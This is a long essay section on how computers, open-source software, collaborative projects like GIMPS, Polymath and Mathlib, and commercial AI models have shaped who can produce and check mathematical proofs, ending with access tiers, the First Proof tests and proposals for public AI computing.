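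Credit was central to the argument. If a famous mathematician claims a theorem but leaves out much of the proof, anyone who fills the gap gets little recognition, so the gap stays and people may stop working in the area. False announcements also delay research. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result that Jaffe and two colleagues were working on. When no proof had appeared two years later, the three resumed work and found two proofs of their own. The Russians later retracted their announcement.

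Michael Atiyah agreed that mathematicians should distinguish rigorous results from heuristic ones, but found Jaffe and Quinn's tone "too authoritarian". He thought mathematics would have been poorer if their view had prevailed in Ramanujan's time. This is a little unfair, since Jaffe and Quinn wanted to publish speculation under an honest label, and Ramanujan's letter to Hardy might have done well under one. The historian Jeremy Gray made the better objection that most of the trouble came from authors who sincerely believed they had a proof, and that a label does not help with honest mistakes.

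Jaffe and Quinn had criticized William Thurston for never fully publishing his proof of a major theorem on three-dimensional spaces. His reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994), became much more famous than their article, and people often forget that he was defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding and that theorems are only part of it. He thought the controversy over the four-color theorem, for example, came from a desire to understand why the theorem is true and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

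He was only partly right. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota had complained in 1985 that a proof should "not only be correct, but insightful". But Hirsch and Thomas doubted whether anyone had properly checked the proof. Gonthier's formalization addressed their doubts but did not make the proof more insightful. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that there was still no simple proof that avoided checking many cases.

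Thurston's account of his own career is more persuasive. As a young man he proved a series of important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the main ones in the conventional way. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. He thought his papers assumed too much background and had created "a high entry barrier", and that others saw few theorems left for them to prove. For his work on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed informal notes to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring, but told him their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

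In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn cautioned Thurston about generalizing from his own extraordinary ability. He could pick up what he needed in conversation, while most mathematicians depend on the literature. Gray had similarly argued that people working far from the main research centers may not know which published claims the experts privately discount.

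For outsiders, the strongest argument on either side is that someone who never hears the seminar gossip needs written proofs to be reliable. But Thurston's foliation papers were reliable, and newcomers still could not enter the field. A formal proof gives outsiders the reliability that Jaffe and Quinn wanted, but it does not solve the problem of explanation that Thurston raised. Thurston wrote in 1994 that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, though he expected software for writing them to become a normal tool soon.

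### Experts still had to find the strategy

Computers changed how mathematicians check proofs much more than they changed who could produce them. Appel and Haken were established researchers at a university. John Koch programmed some of the reducibility tests for his doctoral thesis, and at least five more theses came out of Flyspeck. Students could now earn a doctorate by working with computers, but they still had to get into a doctoral program.

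Flyspeck did lower one barrier. Once Hales had broken the proof into precisely stated lemmas, a formal proof of any lemma was useful no matter who wrote it, and groups in Munich and Hanoi contributed a great deal. But only someone who already understood the proof could have broken it up this way.

AI resembles these earlier tools when it comes to deciding whether to believe a proof. Mathematicians again have arguments too long to read, and again they respond with formalization and independent checks. The main difference in this respect is speed. Flyspeck ended 16 years after Hales announced his proof, while AI companies now often release the formal version with the result.

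The resemblance is much weaker in how the proofs were found. Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, argues that a person conceived the strategy for both the four-color and the Kepler proofs and could explain it to someone else. He contrasts them with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. About ten thousand AI agents produced a 166-page proof in 88 hours, with 616,000 lines of Lean to certify it. As far as Gamburd knew that month, nobody had read all of it.

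The contrast is a little too sharp. Appel and Haken had already found their program coming up with approaches cleverer than their own. OpenAI's agents also had earlier work to build on, as Gamburd says himself. They drew on years of pencil-and-paper work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and on what Alpöge and Buckmaster had done with AI assistance. AI assistance doesn't always make a proof opaque, either. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's earlier results, on related equations, to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Still, Haken worked out the strategy in detail before Appel's final computer runs, and nobody had to do that for the OpenAI proof before the agents could begin.

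In 1976, someone given 1,200 hours on the Illinois computers could have done nothing useful on the four color theorem without knowing Heesch's methods and Haken's improvements to them. Liam Price, the amateur with a ChatGPT subscription, got a new argument from the model, and experts then rewrote it in readable form. Training may therefore matter less for finding a proof than it did in 1976, but access to the technology may matter as much as ever. Heesch knew what he wanted to compute but could not get enough computer time, and mathematicians who cannot use a company's unreleased models are now in a similar position.

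## Software, shared computing and online collaboration

Heesch's difficulty in getting computer time from institutions disappeared within a generation, once ordinary office computers could handle a calculation the size of the four color proof. Mathematicians still needed programs, though, and whoever wrote the programs decided who could use them and who could see how they worked.

### Closed and open programs

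A computer algebra system works with exact expressions, as a person does on paper, where a calculator would round to decimals. It can factor a polynomial, find an integral or count the symmetries of an object. These six are common in pure mathematics:

| System | Origin | Main use | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | University of Waterloo, 1980 | general | sold; core closed, much of the library readable |
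| Mathematica | Wolfram Research, 1988 | general | sold; closed |
| Magma | University of Sydney, 1993 | algebra, number theory | licensed for a fee that covers costs; core closed |
| GAP | Aachen, 1986 | groups, the mathematics of symmetry | free and open |
| PARI | Bordeaux, 1985 | number theory | free and open |
| SageMath | William Stein, 2005 | general; combines GAP, PARI and others | free and open |

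Professors rarely notice the price because their universities pay. Since 2013 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of research, has paid for Magma at universities and nonprofit research institutes across the United States. This removed the cost only for people whom a university had already admitted or hired. Others can still run short Magma calculations on a public web page or learn one of the free systems.

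David Joyner and William Stein argued against closed programs in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007. According to Linuxlookup's *Open Source Math*, they quoted Joachim Neubüser, the founder of GAP, who held that in mathematics information is free and "everything is laid open for checking." Neubüser gave the example of a theorem in a library book, whose proof anyone can read and which they can then use for life without paying. A program's license must be renewed, however, and the buyer may never learn how the program works.

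If a proof relies on a closed-source program, a referee can rerun the program, but a mistake in the code will probably produce the same error again. In 2013 three Spanish mathematicians, Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Luis Varona, noticed that Mathematica and Maple gave different values for a determinant, a number computed from a square table of other numbers. Mathematica's value was wrong, and the program could give two different answers for the same table. They reported the fault, but it was still there months later, and they could not fix it themselves because the code was closed.

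Open-source programs have such faults too. *Beyond the black box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes one in SageMath's determinant calculations and how SageMath's users and developers helped fix it. The Spanish group found Mathematica's error without reading any code, by comparing the results of two systems. Durusau recommends this kind of comparison in a blog post on whether to trust Wolfram's software.

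Another argument for commercial software is that it pays for upkeep. Wolfram (2019), on the company's own blog, says that volunteers can quickly write a promising first version, but that paid employees do better at the dull work of testing, documentation and years of maintenance. Stein's career supports part of this. He started SageMath as a free alternative to the commercial systems, and in 2016 he turned from university work to his own company because he had concluded that grants would not pay for what the software needed.

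Stein writes in *some panel discussion statements* that, as a referee for top journals, he has rejected papers because they depended fundamentally on closed software. But he adds that nobody should trust any software automatically. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* are milder, saying only that it may be important to provide source code for less standard packages and custom programs.

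Stein's rule seems too broad, because secret code matters much less when a reader can check the answer some other way. For example, anyone can check a closed program's factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors together, but the reader has no such test when a long search finds nothing.

### Formulas found by experiment

PSLQ is an algorithm for discovering formulas, and it gives answers that a reader can check. Given numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, it looks for an integer relation, which is a list of whole numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, not all zero, for which *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ = 0. As Bailey and Borwein (2020) explain in *PSLQ*, such an algorithm either finds the whole numbers or shows that none exist below a certain size.

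Euclid's method repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger. Euler, Jacobi and Poincaré all failed to extend it to longer lists of numbers. Helaman Ferguson extended it in 1977 and later found a much faster method, PSLQ, according to NERSC, a US government computing center. PSLQ keeps replacing numbers in the list with whole-number combinations of them until one combination equals zero to the available precision. This requires very precise arithmetic, so the method was impractical until powerful computers were available.

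In the mid-1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe applied PSLQ to π. They gave it nine numbers, each computed to high precision. One was π, and the other eight were the sums *S*₁ to *S*₈, where *S*ₖ adds up 1/(16ʲ(8*j* + *k*)) for *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. PSLQ returned the relation π = 4*S*₁ − 2*S*₄ − *S*₅ − *S*₆. Written out, it is

π = Σ (1/16ʲ) × [4/(8*j* + 1) − 2/(8*j* + 4) − 1/(8*j* + 5) − 1/(8*j* + 6)], summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

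The first three terms already give 3.14159. There are about 320 billion ways to combine nine numbers using integer coefficients between −9 and 9, so a few combinations will equal zero to nine or ten decimal places by chance. A relation that holds to 50 places is almost certainly not a coincidence.

It still isn't a proof. In *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996) gave one in half a page. They turned the sums into an integral and left it as an exercise "most easily done in Maple or Mathematica". A patient reader can do it by hand, so it doesn't matter that those programs are closed. The three also remarked that the proof "entirely conceals the route to discovery", which had been guesswork and a long search.

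The formula made it possible to compute distant digits of π without computing the earlier ones. To get the base-16 digits after position *n*, one multiplies each term by 16ⁿ and throws away the whole-number part. The numbers stay small, so the computation needs almost no memory. Bailey and his coauthors reached the ten billionth digit using idle time on NASA workstations.

Work of this kind already had a journal, *Experimental Mathematics*, which David Epstein, Silvio Levy and the publisher Klaus Peters started in 1992. Mathematicians had always calculated examples before guessing a theorem, but they usually left the calculations out of the paper. The journal printed conjectures suggested by experiments, along with the data, and kept the usual standard that only a proof settles a question. This was close to the labeled speculation that Jaffe and Quinn proposed a year later, and it opened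 the literature to results that would earlier have gone unpublished.

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University also wanted to make the computer's part visible, and listed his computer as an author. Its name, Shalosh B. Ekhad, is Hebrew for "three B one", after an AT&T 3B1 that he once used. In 1990 a leading combinatorics journal printed a very short proof with Ekhad as the sole author. The proof used a method by Zeilberger and Herbert Wilf, which works roughly as follows. Suppose one wants to show that the numbers in row *n* of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ. Let *F*(*n*, *k*) be the *k*th number in row *n* divided by 2ⁿ, so that each row should now add up to 1. The computer looks for a second function *G* with

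*F*(*n* + 1, *k*) − *F*(*n*, *k*) = *G*(*n*, *k* + 1) − *G*(*n*, *k*).

Summing this equation over all *k* makes the right side cancel to zero, so every row has the same total, which is 1 because row 0 adds up to 1. Finding *G* takes a clever algorithm, but anyone can check it with a few lines of school algebra, so nobody had to trust Ekhad. Zeilberger included Ekhad in the byline because he thought mathematicians should acknowledge how much their machines contribute. Most publishers' current rules on AI would not allow that byline.

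### Lending a computer

Colin Percival, a Canadian student, used a formula of this kind and split the calculation among volunteers' idle computers. By 2000 he had found the quadrillionth binary digit of π. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which George Woltman founded in 1996, is a much longer-lived project of the same type. A Mersenne prime is a prime of the form 2ᵖ − 1, such as 31, which is 2⁵ − 1.

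A GIMPS volunteer downloads a free program and doesn't need to know any mathematics. The project's server assigns the computer an exponent *p*, and the program tests in the background whether 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, then sends back the result. The definitive test starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1, which is prime exactly when the remainder is 0 after *p* − 2 steps. For *p* = 5 the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. The prime that GIMPS announced in 2024 has *p* = 136,279,841 and more than 41 million digits, and testing it takes over 136 million steps.

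For almost 25 years, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) had a second computer repeat every first primality test to catch hardware errors. According to the GIMPS home page, since 2020 the program has instead produced a file that lets the project confirm a result with less than 0.5% of the original work. The project can therefore trust a result regardless of who submitted it.

GIMPS officially credits the 2024 discovery to "L. Durant, M. Preda, G. Woltman, A. Blosser, et al." Luke Durant ran the computers, Mihai Preda and Woltman wrote the software, and Aaron Blosser maintains the server. The "et al." covers the thousands of volunteers who ruled out other candidates. Under GIMPS's *Terms and Conditions of Use*, a participant whose computer finds a prime receives $3,000 and must keep quiet about it for up to 90 days. Participants also sign over to GIMPS any claim to a $150,000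 prize for the first prime with 100 million digits. GIMPS would give a third of that prize to the discoverer and a third to a mathematical charity, and keep the rest.

Until 2024, all the project's primes had come from ordinary personal computers. Durant, a former employee of the chipmaker Nvidia, used graphics processors, the chips that also run AI models. He rented thousands of them in 17 countries, often at a discount when other customers did not need them. Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number* cites the Washington Post for the cost. Durant planned to donate the $3,000 to a school.

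Anyone can still join GIMPS for free, and Durant relied on software that Preda had given away. But the chance of finding a prime grows with the number of candidates a person can test, so people who rent data centers now have an advantage over those with only a home computer. People who pay for AI models have a similar advantage.

### Polymath

A prime search splits into pieces that people can work on separately. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large group could also solve a problem that does not split up this way. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes him contrasting such a problem with prime searches on idle PCs.

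Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem as a test. It concerns a kind of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. For any fixed share of the squares, however small, anyone who fills that share of a board with enough dimensions must complete a line. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

He began with twelve rules and had fifteen after several days of comments from readers, as Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, recounts. Participants were to post short, unfinished thoughts, even wrong ones. They were not to go away and calculate on paper, because the point was to think in public. Barany notes that people treated this rule as a guideline.

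Six weeks later Gowers announced a solution. The papers appeared under the name D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials stand for the theorem. Anyone could have taken part, but six people did most of the work, all professional mathematicians and "usual suspects", as Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) put it. In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) also found that a few people did most of the work, but that almost everyone who took part wrote something influential. In later projects a schoolteacher and a priest made contributions that Gowers called "genuinely useful".

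In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared these research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which readers solved olympiad problems under the same format. Dozens of people took part in each kind of project, but a few people dominated the research projects substantially more than the olympiad ones. Since the invitation was equally open, the likely reason is that fewer readers had anything to offer on an unsolved problem. The comparison is imperfect because readers usually finished an olympiad problem within two days, which left little time for anyone to drop out.

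The most successful project began in 2013 and set out to improve Yitang Zhang's bound of 70 million for prime gaps. Zhang's argument uses sets of whole numbers, such as {0, 2, 6}, that can be shifted along the number line to land on primes. The set {0, 2, 4} does not work, because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a set admissible if it avoids this problem for every prime. Zhang showed that any admissible set with 3,500,000 members lands on at least two primes infinitely often. The gap between those primes cannot exceed the width of the set, so his bound could be improved by finding a narrower set of that size or by showing that a set with fewer members is enough.

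Finding narrower sets required no understanding of Zhang's proof. Andrew Sutherland, who in 2026 would help check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found Zhang's techniques well outside his main area, but he knew how to write programs to search for the sets. Other groups worked on different steps of the proof and passed each improvement to the group working on the next step. They brought the bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, then reached 600 with his own simpler method and joined the project, which got to 246. The project's first paper was 163 pages long, and nobody had needed to keep track of the whole argument during the work.

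Terence Tao estimated that even this project had only "a dozen or two active participants" in the group's retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). Many more people watched, including Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate in Memphis who followed it like a spectator sport. He started a seminar with classmates, but they stayed quiet because they "had nothing to contribute". David Roberts, a category theorist in Adelaide, could not understand Zhang's preprint until he read Tao's explanations of tools that specialists usually take for granted.

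Taking part was riskier for people without permanent jobs. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, could not tell whether a committee would count his work as authorship, and colleagues admired his "bravery" in making mistakes so publicly. Maynard had the same worry about hiring committees. The journal that published the retrospective rejected the pseudonym and asked for real names.

*Strength in numbers* (2014) quotes Tao as saying that Polymath "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer". He thought it worked when a problem could be split into parts that known techniques could handle, but less well when the problem needed a new idea. Later projects that grew out of Polymath choose their problems accordingly. MIT's PRIMES program and the Art of Problem Solving have run one of them, CrowdMath, since 2016, and its organizers pick unsolved questions that they consider approachable, according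 to *CrowdMath* (2026).

The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* call for Polymath to be a team effort and "not a competition". Its record bound on prime gaps, 246, stood for twelve years and was then broken in a race. In late summer 2026 Julia Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240 without AI. One AI company used her work to reach 212, and another, OpenAI, reached 186. In a September 3 post, theHigherGeometer (2026) agreed with the phrase "unedifying spectacle".

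### Mathlib

Lean's library, Mathlib, is a large open collaboration that has lasted much longer. It began in 2017, and several hundred people have contributed. Anyone can propose an addition. Lean has already checked the proof, so reviewers look at whether the definitions are useful, whether the theorem is general enough, and whether the library already has it. A contribution can be a single lemma, which suits people with little spare time.

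Some of those people are students, including undergraduates at Imperial College London who worked with Kevin Buzzard to define schemes in Lean. Schemes are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, and students usually meet them in graduate school. ACM at Illinois' *Making Mathematics Open Source* (2025) says that proof assistants have also brought in software engineers and others from less traditional academic backgrounds. Like Polymath's participants, the contributors have published under a collective name, "The mathlib Community".

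The library still has gatekeepers. A few dozen maintainers make the final decision on each addition, and proposals can wait weeks because reviewers are scarce. Most contributors also formalize known theorems, which is real mathematical work, but someone else has already decided that those theorems were worth proving.

### What to ask and whom to believe

By the 2010s someone with a laptop could do more computation than Appel and Haken had, read most new papers for free on arXiv, and follow a discussion among leading number theorists from Memphis or Adelaide. Obscure literature also became easier to find. After the prime-gaps group used special functions to solve an optimization problem, readers soon pointed out that others had already solved it, partly in unpublished notes. MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer one another's questions, helped individuals find earlier work in the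 same way, although *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (2013) describes its users as highly specialized and its research as inaccessible to the general public.

These tools did little to help people choose a question. PSLQ can test a list of nine numbers, but Bailey and his coauthors had to come up with the list themselves. A GIMPS volunteer tests whatever exponent the server assigns. Gibson could read every comment on prime gaps as it appeared without knowing what to add.

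Persuading others to read a proof also remained hard. Tao was skeptical when he first heard of Zhang's theorem, partly because Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. He mentioned it publicly only after a trusted friend described the argument to him and told him that the *Annals* had accepted the paper.

In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a claimed proof that P does not equal NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians used the Polymath wiki to go through the manuscript and soon agreed that its errors were probably beyond repair. The refereeing was fast and open, but most people who send out such proofs never get a reply. Deolalikar got readers largely because Stephen Cook, who had first posed the problem, called the manuscript "a relatively serious claim" in an email that spread widely.

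## Who can use the strongest models

Free software had narrowed the gap between amateurs and professors, but AI models have brought back large differences in access. Which models people can use depends on how much they can pay and, for the strongest models, on whether they work for the company that built them.

### Four levels of access

In late 2026 there are roughly four levels:

| Level | Price | What it provides |
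|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | nothing | weaker models, with usage limits |
| Subscription | $8 to $500 a month | stronger models, up to an allowance |
| Large budget | by the amount of text | many agents working at once |
| Unreleased model | not for sale | the developer's newest model, for its staff and people it invites |

Anthropic's free plan does not include its strongest public models, the Claude Fable series, according to the company's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers to Claude Pro, which costs $20 a month, can use Fable only by paying extra for each use. The Max plan costs $100 a month and gives five times Pro's usage, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* Max subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

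OpenAI divides its subscribers similarly. Notebookcheck reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, people on the $20 plan could use it in the company's tools for programming and long tasks but not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists higher plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The $500 plan adds a faster mode that uses up the allowance eight times as quickly.

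Both companies also sell their models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices as Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). People who buy tokens often write a harness, a program that calls a model repeatedly, for instance to have one copy criticize another copy's proof. How much they can use the models then depends mainly on their budget.

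Open-weight models are hard to place in the table. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it without a subscription. The best ones are some months behind the leading companies' public models, and the largest need far more memory than a laptop has. A mathematician working alone may therefore get less from them than from a $100 plan, while a department with its own computers could run many copies at once. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has downloaded, or see what the user types into it.

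Academics may also get access through their universities, but an administrator often decides which models they can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, members of a university workspace can use the models enabled there. OpenAI listed its business and enterprise plans, but not its university plan, among those that would receive GPT-6 Pro, a stronger version of Astra. Anthropic discounts its team and enterprise plans for eligible nonprofit organizations, but has no standing discount for individuals.

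### First Proof

A test called First Proof gave the clearest measure of how far the companies' internal systems were ahead of public ones. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one, usually in five pages or less, but kept the answers encrypted until February 13, so no model could look them up. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that lead to a main theorem.

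*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers first tried two of the best public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, giving each model one request per question and no follow-up. The models produced confident proofs, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, amateurs and professionals then spent a week building harnesses around public models and solved only one more question.

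The companies did much better, solving eight questions between them, compared with three for everyone using public models. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an unreleased model had probably solved questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though only five of seven experts accepted its answer to question 8.

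Part of that gap came from human help. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts for some questions. Google's staff did not intervene while Aletheia worked, but they ran two versions of it and chose which answer to put forward.

Computing power mattered too. Question 7 took about ten times as much computation as Google had previously seen Aletheia use. One of Aletheia's two versions solved four questions using the same base model as the publicly available Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's lead therefore came partly from its harness and its spending, which an outside group with enough money might have matched. OpenAI's model was still in training during the test, and nobody outside the company could have rented it. It solved questions 9 and 10 first, then 6, and then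 4 two days later.

Nature reported that the organizers never officially verified the February answers. OpenAI first counted question 2 among its successes but later withdrew that claim. The eight-to-three score is rough, but the gap is too large to be due to the doubtful answers alone.

The organizers of First Proof's second round turned down offers to test internal models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Moskowitz (*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*) that a public service for mathematicians had to test models mathematicians could use. The team ran every system itself, and 30 experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them.

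In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from universities. All three harnesses relied mainly on models from OpenAI or Google, so the round did not show what a harness could do with an open-weight model. At least one system gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten new problems. Public systems in June did about as well as the companies' internal ones had in February, but the problems were different, so this comparison does not measure exactly how many months the public was behind.

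ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. The most successful system, ProofCouncil, cost $3,186, and a harness from UCLA cost $4,799. The organizers wrote that the public could in principle use these models, but added in a footnote, "Given sufficient funding."

Liam Price, the amateur with the ChatGPT subscription, worked with researchers from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University to build ProofCouncil. An outsider who joins such a team can use a budget that few people have on their own.

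Spending more did not guarantee a proof. Running ProofCouncil on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT cost $951, but none of the four systems made substantial progress on it. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system often got stuck trying to fix one flaw in a proof. Running several attempts in parallel might help, but would cost substantially more.

### One subscription against 10,000 agents

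Price's model worked on his problem for about 80 minutes. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. That is about 660,000 times as much agent time as Price used.

That ratio is probably too high. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company moved agents over from other problems as the work went on, so 10,000 were probably not working on Navier–Stokes the whole time. The amount of work in an agent-hour also varies. An agent may spend part of an hour waiting for a program to finish, and a single request from a subscriber may start several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's model was also far stronger than Price's. The company called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which came out months after Price's result. And the problems differed greatly in difficulty, so the ratio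 does not show how efficiently either side worked.

The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) used the same price to estimate a cost of $15 million for the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. By comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem in the June test.

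But a major result from an unreleased model doesn't have to cost millions. During the same effort, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total, to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. If those agents produced text as fast as the ones working on Navier–Stokes, the run would have cost roughly $37,000 at Astra's price, or more if the figure of 880,000 hours is too high. Some research grants could cover that, so the main obstacle for outsiders would have been that OpenAI was not selling the model.

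### Who pays

Young mathematicians often pay for AI themselves. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdocs how they paid for their subscriptions. Of the 181 who answered, 62% paid out of pocket, 23% had a subscription through a department or university, 20% through an advisor or research group, and 12% had free access from an AI company. Some gave more than one answer.

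Universities or foundations usually pay for the commercial software that mathematicians use, such as Magma, but a $100-a-month AI plan costs a student $1,200 a year. One respondent feared that the job market would become a "big class struggle" between people who could afford the most powerful models and those who could not. Unequal access to computing was among the three worries that respondents shared most widely, whatever they thought of AI in general.

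Most respondents were in the United States, so the survey provides little information about poorer countries, where the same prices are a larger share of income. In 2023, for example, India set its standard stipend for new doctoral researchers at 37,000 rupees a month, or a little over $400. A $100 plan would cost about a quarter of that.

Anthropic varies the price of Claude Pro by region, and OpenAI does so in some countries for ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 in the United States. But OpenAI introduced Go to give people more use of a fast, light model, which is not what someone trying to prove a theorem needs most.

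In some countries, paying more does not help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves mainland China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic's location limits apply even to its free chatbot. Open-weight models matter most to people whom the American companies do not serve. Mathematicians in China can use strong models from Chinese companies, many of them open-weight. A mathematician in Tehran can download the open-weight ones, but needs a computer large enough to run them.

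### Has AI made access more equal?

Stanislav Smirnov of the University of Geneva, who won a Fields Medal in 2010, told the Chinese magazine China Newsweek that he had not seen the recent breakthroughs do much to equalize access to knowledge yet, because most of them had used models that were not public (*数学在被毁灭？*, 2026). He thought things would go much better if AI companies shared their resources with mathematicians instead of trying to do everything themselves, and he expected them to start soon.

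The European Mathematical Society objected on similar grounds two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the society celebrated the achievement but called the use of a model that others could not generally access "a major problem" for open science and equal opportunities.

Smirnov's description fits the largest results better than the rest. Price used an ordinary subscription. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge used Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex extensively for their work on fluid equations. Codex mostly ran a model that any paying customer could use. But Alpöge worked for Anthropic, so the collaboration was not typical of what a university mathematician could arrange.

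The companies' best reply is that internal models preview what everyone will soon have. OpenAI said in February that it looked forward to bringing the abilities from First Proof to its public models, and the June results suggest that public models did improve quickly. Prices have also fallen. The tokens that cost $117 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June would have cost about $34 at GPT-6 Astra's price three months later. Part of that difference arises because 5.5 Pro was a premium version and Astra a standard one, but Astra was also the newer model.

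Although a given level of ability gets cheaper, access to the best available model can get more expensive. OpenAI added its $500 plan above the $200 one and reduced the allowance for new $200 subscribers, saying that its models had become more efficient. Anthropic let Claude Pro subscribers use Fable 5 within their normal allowance until July 19, then began charging them extra for it.

Waiting a few months for a model matters little to a mathematician who needs help with a routine lemma or with reading the literature, but someone working on a famous open problem may see it solved by people with earlier access. OpenAI tried its new model on every open Millennium Prize problem before anyone outside could use it, and no later release can give others the chance to try it first. The companies' promise of eventual access is therefore enough for most daily work, but not for the competition over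 major results.

### Proposed remedies

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of mathematicians and other scholars wrote after a conference in the Netherlands, asks governments to fund public computing at the university, national and international levels. It also calls for research laboratories financially independent of industry. It suggests that individual mathematicians consider whether a small or non-proprietary system is enough for the task.

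Public money could support many people if it paid for modest projects. ProofCouncil cost an average of about $350 per problem in the June test, so the $6.5 million that a Navier–Stokes run would cost at public prices could pay for around 18,000 attempts at that rate. But computers alone would not give a public center a frontier model. The center could run open-weight models or buy time on the companies' released ones, but to match an unreleased model, it would probably have to train its own.

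Some people want governments to do that together, as they did for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries share the cost of machines few could afford alone. In September 2026 Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the Université de Montréal argued on Terence Tao's blog that public money should fund frontier AI for academic research, citing Canadian and European plans for public AI computing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a blueprint for a European institution that would build trustworthy AI, though not specifically for mathematicians.

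Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a "CERN for AI" but thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that companies and governments would have reason to accept. Another weakness of the comparison with CERN is that a particle accelerator can remain useful for decades, while a model may fall behind within months, so a public laboratory would have to keep paying to train new ones. It would also need a committee to decide who could use them, and people without a university post would be excluded unless the rules let them apply.

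Company grants could start sooner because the companies already have the models. Some of this already happens, since 12% of surveyed subscribers have free access. But the company chooses who gets help, and it may be working on the same problem. Buckmaster published an email exchange from shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement in which someone at OpenAI offered him computing power and, in the same message, said that details of his work would be useful "to avoid competing". An independent committee could award the computing time instead, without telling the company what each project was about. First Proof keeps some distance by accepting only unrestricted donations from AI companies and not using them to pay its editors or directors.

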